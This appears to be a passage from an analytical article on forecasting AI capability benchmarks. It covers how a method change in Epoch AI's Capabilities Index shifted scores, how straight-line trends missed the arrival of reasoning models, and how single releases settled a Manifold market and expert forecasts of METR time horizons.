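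Fable 5.2 only just fits. Its score is 5.7 points above the line, nearly five months of progress at the recent rate. But Epoch AI changed its statistical method on 4 November, and older models also score higher in the new edition. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*, *Claude Opus 4.6*, *GPT-5.2* and *Claude Opus 4.5* give these values:

| Model | 1 September table | November edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
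| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 152 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155 | +1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 156 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 160 | +2.3 |

New benchmark results may account for some of these changes. If Fable 5.2's score rose by a similar amount, it would have been between 171.1 and 172.4 on the September scale, still well above the trend line.

The new edition may instead have stretched the upper part of the scale. Opus 4.8 was 7.7 points above GPT-5 in September and is now 10 points above it. Shrinking Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-5 in the same proportion would lower Fable 5.2's score to 168, almost on the line. However, Opus 4.5 was level with GPT-5 in September and still gained 2 points, which a stretch alone can't explain. A better check would be to apply the new method to the records up to 9 June, refit the line and compare Fable 5.2 with the refitted line.

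The adjustment matters more for a crossing date. On the new scale, Fable 5.2 passed 170 about two months before the trend line did. If it would have scored 168 on the old scale, no model had passed 170 by then, and the prediction of an early January crossing could still have proved correct.

GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to check because the available results don't include its exact score. On 17 November, the day GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Epoch AI reported that it and Fable 5.2 were the top two models on the index. If Carbon's score was still 169.8, GPT-6.2 Astra scored above that. The interval for that day is 164.6 to 174.3, which includes every score between Carbon's and Fable 5.2's. But the interval applies only to record models, so a second-place score wouldn't test it.

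With Carbon included, all four probable records are inside the interval. That is encouraging but not strong evidence that the interval is accurate. If the results were independent, an interval that contained only 70% of results would still contain all four about a quarter of the time. These results aren't fully independent, since an error in the slope would affect all four. The interval is also wide. On 3 September it covered 8.8 points, or more than seven months of progress.

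### The forecast that missed reasoning models

Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the leading models available at the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. This forecast would have slightly underestimated the scores of the models that came out, probably because developers quickly adopted reasoning models. Every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

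They chose the date deliberately and call it "in some sense maximally pessimistic". OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September, so their effect was absent from the fitted data but fell almost entirely within the forecast period. Moving the date six months earlier would have left more of the forecast period unaffected, and moving it six months later would have included some reasoning models in the fit.

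Repeating the exercise with Epoch AI's September 2026 scores gives a much larger error. A least-squares line through the five records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises only 2.3 points a year, because GPT-4 went almost a year without a clearly better successor. The line predicts a score of 131 for 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-5 scores 150, well above the standard 90% prediction interval of about 126 to 137.

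The result also depends on where the data starts. Meta's LLaMA-65B came out 18 days before GPT-4 and scores 109.7. Adding it raises the prediction for August 2025 from 131 to 140. Epoch AI starts its line at GPT-4, which it considers the first true frontier model in the data. A different choice of early models may partly explain why the miss was smaller in the original paper.

A forecast from August 2025 would have done far better. A line fitted to the six reasoning records up to GPT-5 predicts 162 for 9 June 2026, when Fable 5 scored 162.5. Across the seven records set in those ten months, the largest error is 2.3 points, for GPT-5 Pro. The test favours the forecast because it uses scores revised as late as September 2026 and leaves out the older models that would have flattened the line.

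Ho and colleagues also forecast future scores in late 2025, projecting a gain of 0.55 units a year on their original scale. Their line reaches 4.4 units in October 2028, or roughly 192 on the ECI scale. For June 2026 it implies a score of about 161, close to Fable 5's. They describe the forecast as naive because it leaves out the causes of progress. Scores could fall below the line if training compute grows more slowly, or rise above it if AI systems speed up research.

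Straight-line trends have predicted scores well between changes in how developers build models, but badly across the change in 2024. A forecast for several years ahead should combine the usual prediction interval with some probability of another break in the trend. Past scores are little help in choosing that probability because they contain only one clear break.

### When one release decides a yearly forecast

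Year-end forecasts usually concern the best public score, so one unusually strong release can decide them early. In *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold, users bet on the highest ECI that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December. An undated snapshot of the market put the chance of a result below 170 at about 28%. Fable 5.2's score of 173.4 rules out such a result unless Epoch AI revises the score downwards.

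Changes to the index can also affect the market's result. If Epoch AI changes its method, the market normally settles on the latest official scores, although the person who settles it can adjust them if their meaning has changed. Each outcome is a five-point range. Another upward revision of 2 points would therefore move Fable 5.2 from the 170–175 range to the next one without any new model, and someone who predicted progress correctly could lose the bet.

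Experts faced a similar problem forecasting METR's time horizon. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from a baseline of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

By early May, the time horizon was only 18 minutes short of the experts' median forecast for the end of the year. That median implied 1.2 doublings from the baseline, and Mythos Preview alone accounted for just over one. Even at METR's long-run rate since 2019, a doubling every 196 days, the horizon would grow by the remaining 18 minutes in less than four weeks.

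The experts' median forecast was probably too low. If about eight months of the year remained when they answered, it implied a doubling time of around 207 days, close to METR's long-run rate but much longer than the 89 days METR found for the trend since 2024. METR calculated those rates for the 50% horizon, while the experts were forecasting the 80% horizon. If the two grow at a similar pace, the typical expert seems to have expected the faster growth of the previous two years to end.

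One release can't show that the experts were poor forecasters. Even a calibrated median is too low half the time. Half the panel answered 3.4 hours or more, and some of them may have expected a model like Mythos Preview. Judging the group's uncertainty would require each expert's range as well as the median, and results from many separate questions. Several questions about time horizons in 2026 wouldn't be enough, because the same release would affect all of them.

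Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February, before outsiders could measure it. A low forecast may therefore reflect secrecy as much as poor judgement about the speed of progress.

The final result also depends on METR's testing schedule. If METR published no higher 80% horizon before the end of the year, the official best would stay at 3 hours 6 minutes and the experts' median would look almost exactly right, even if developers had released much more capable models since May.
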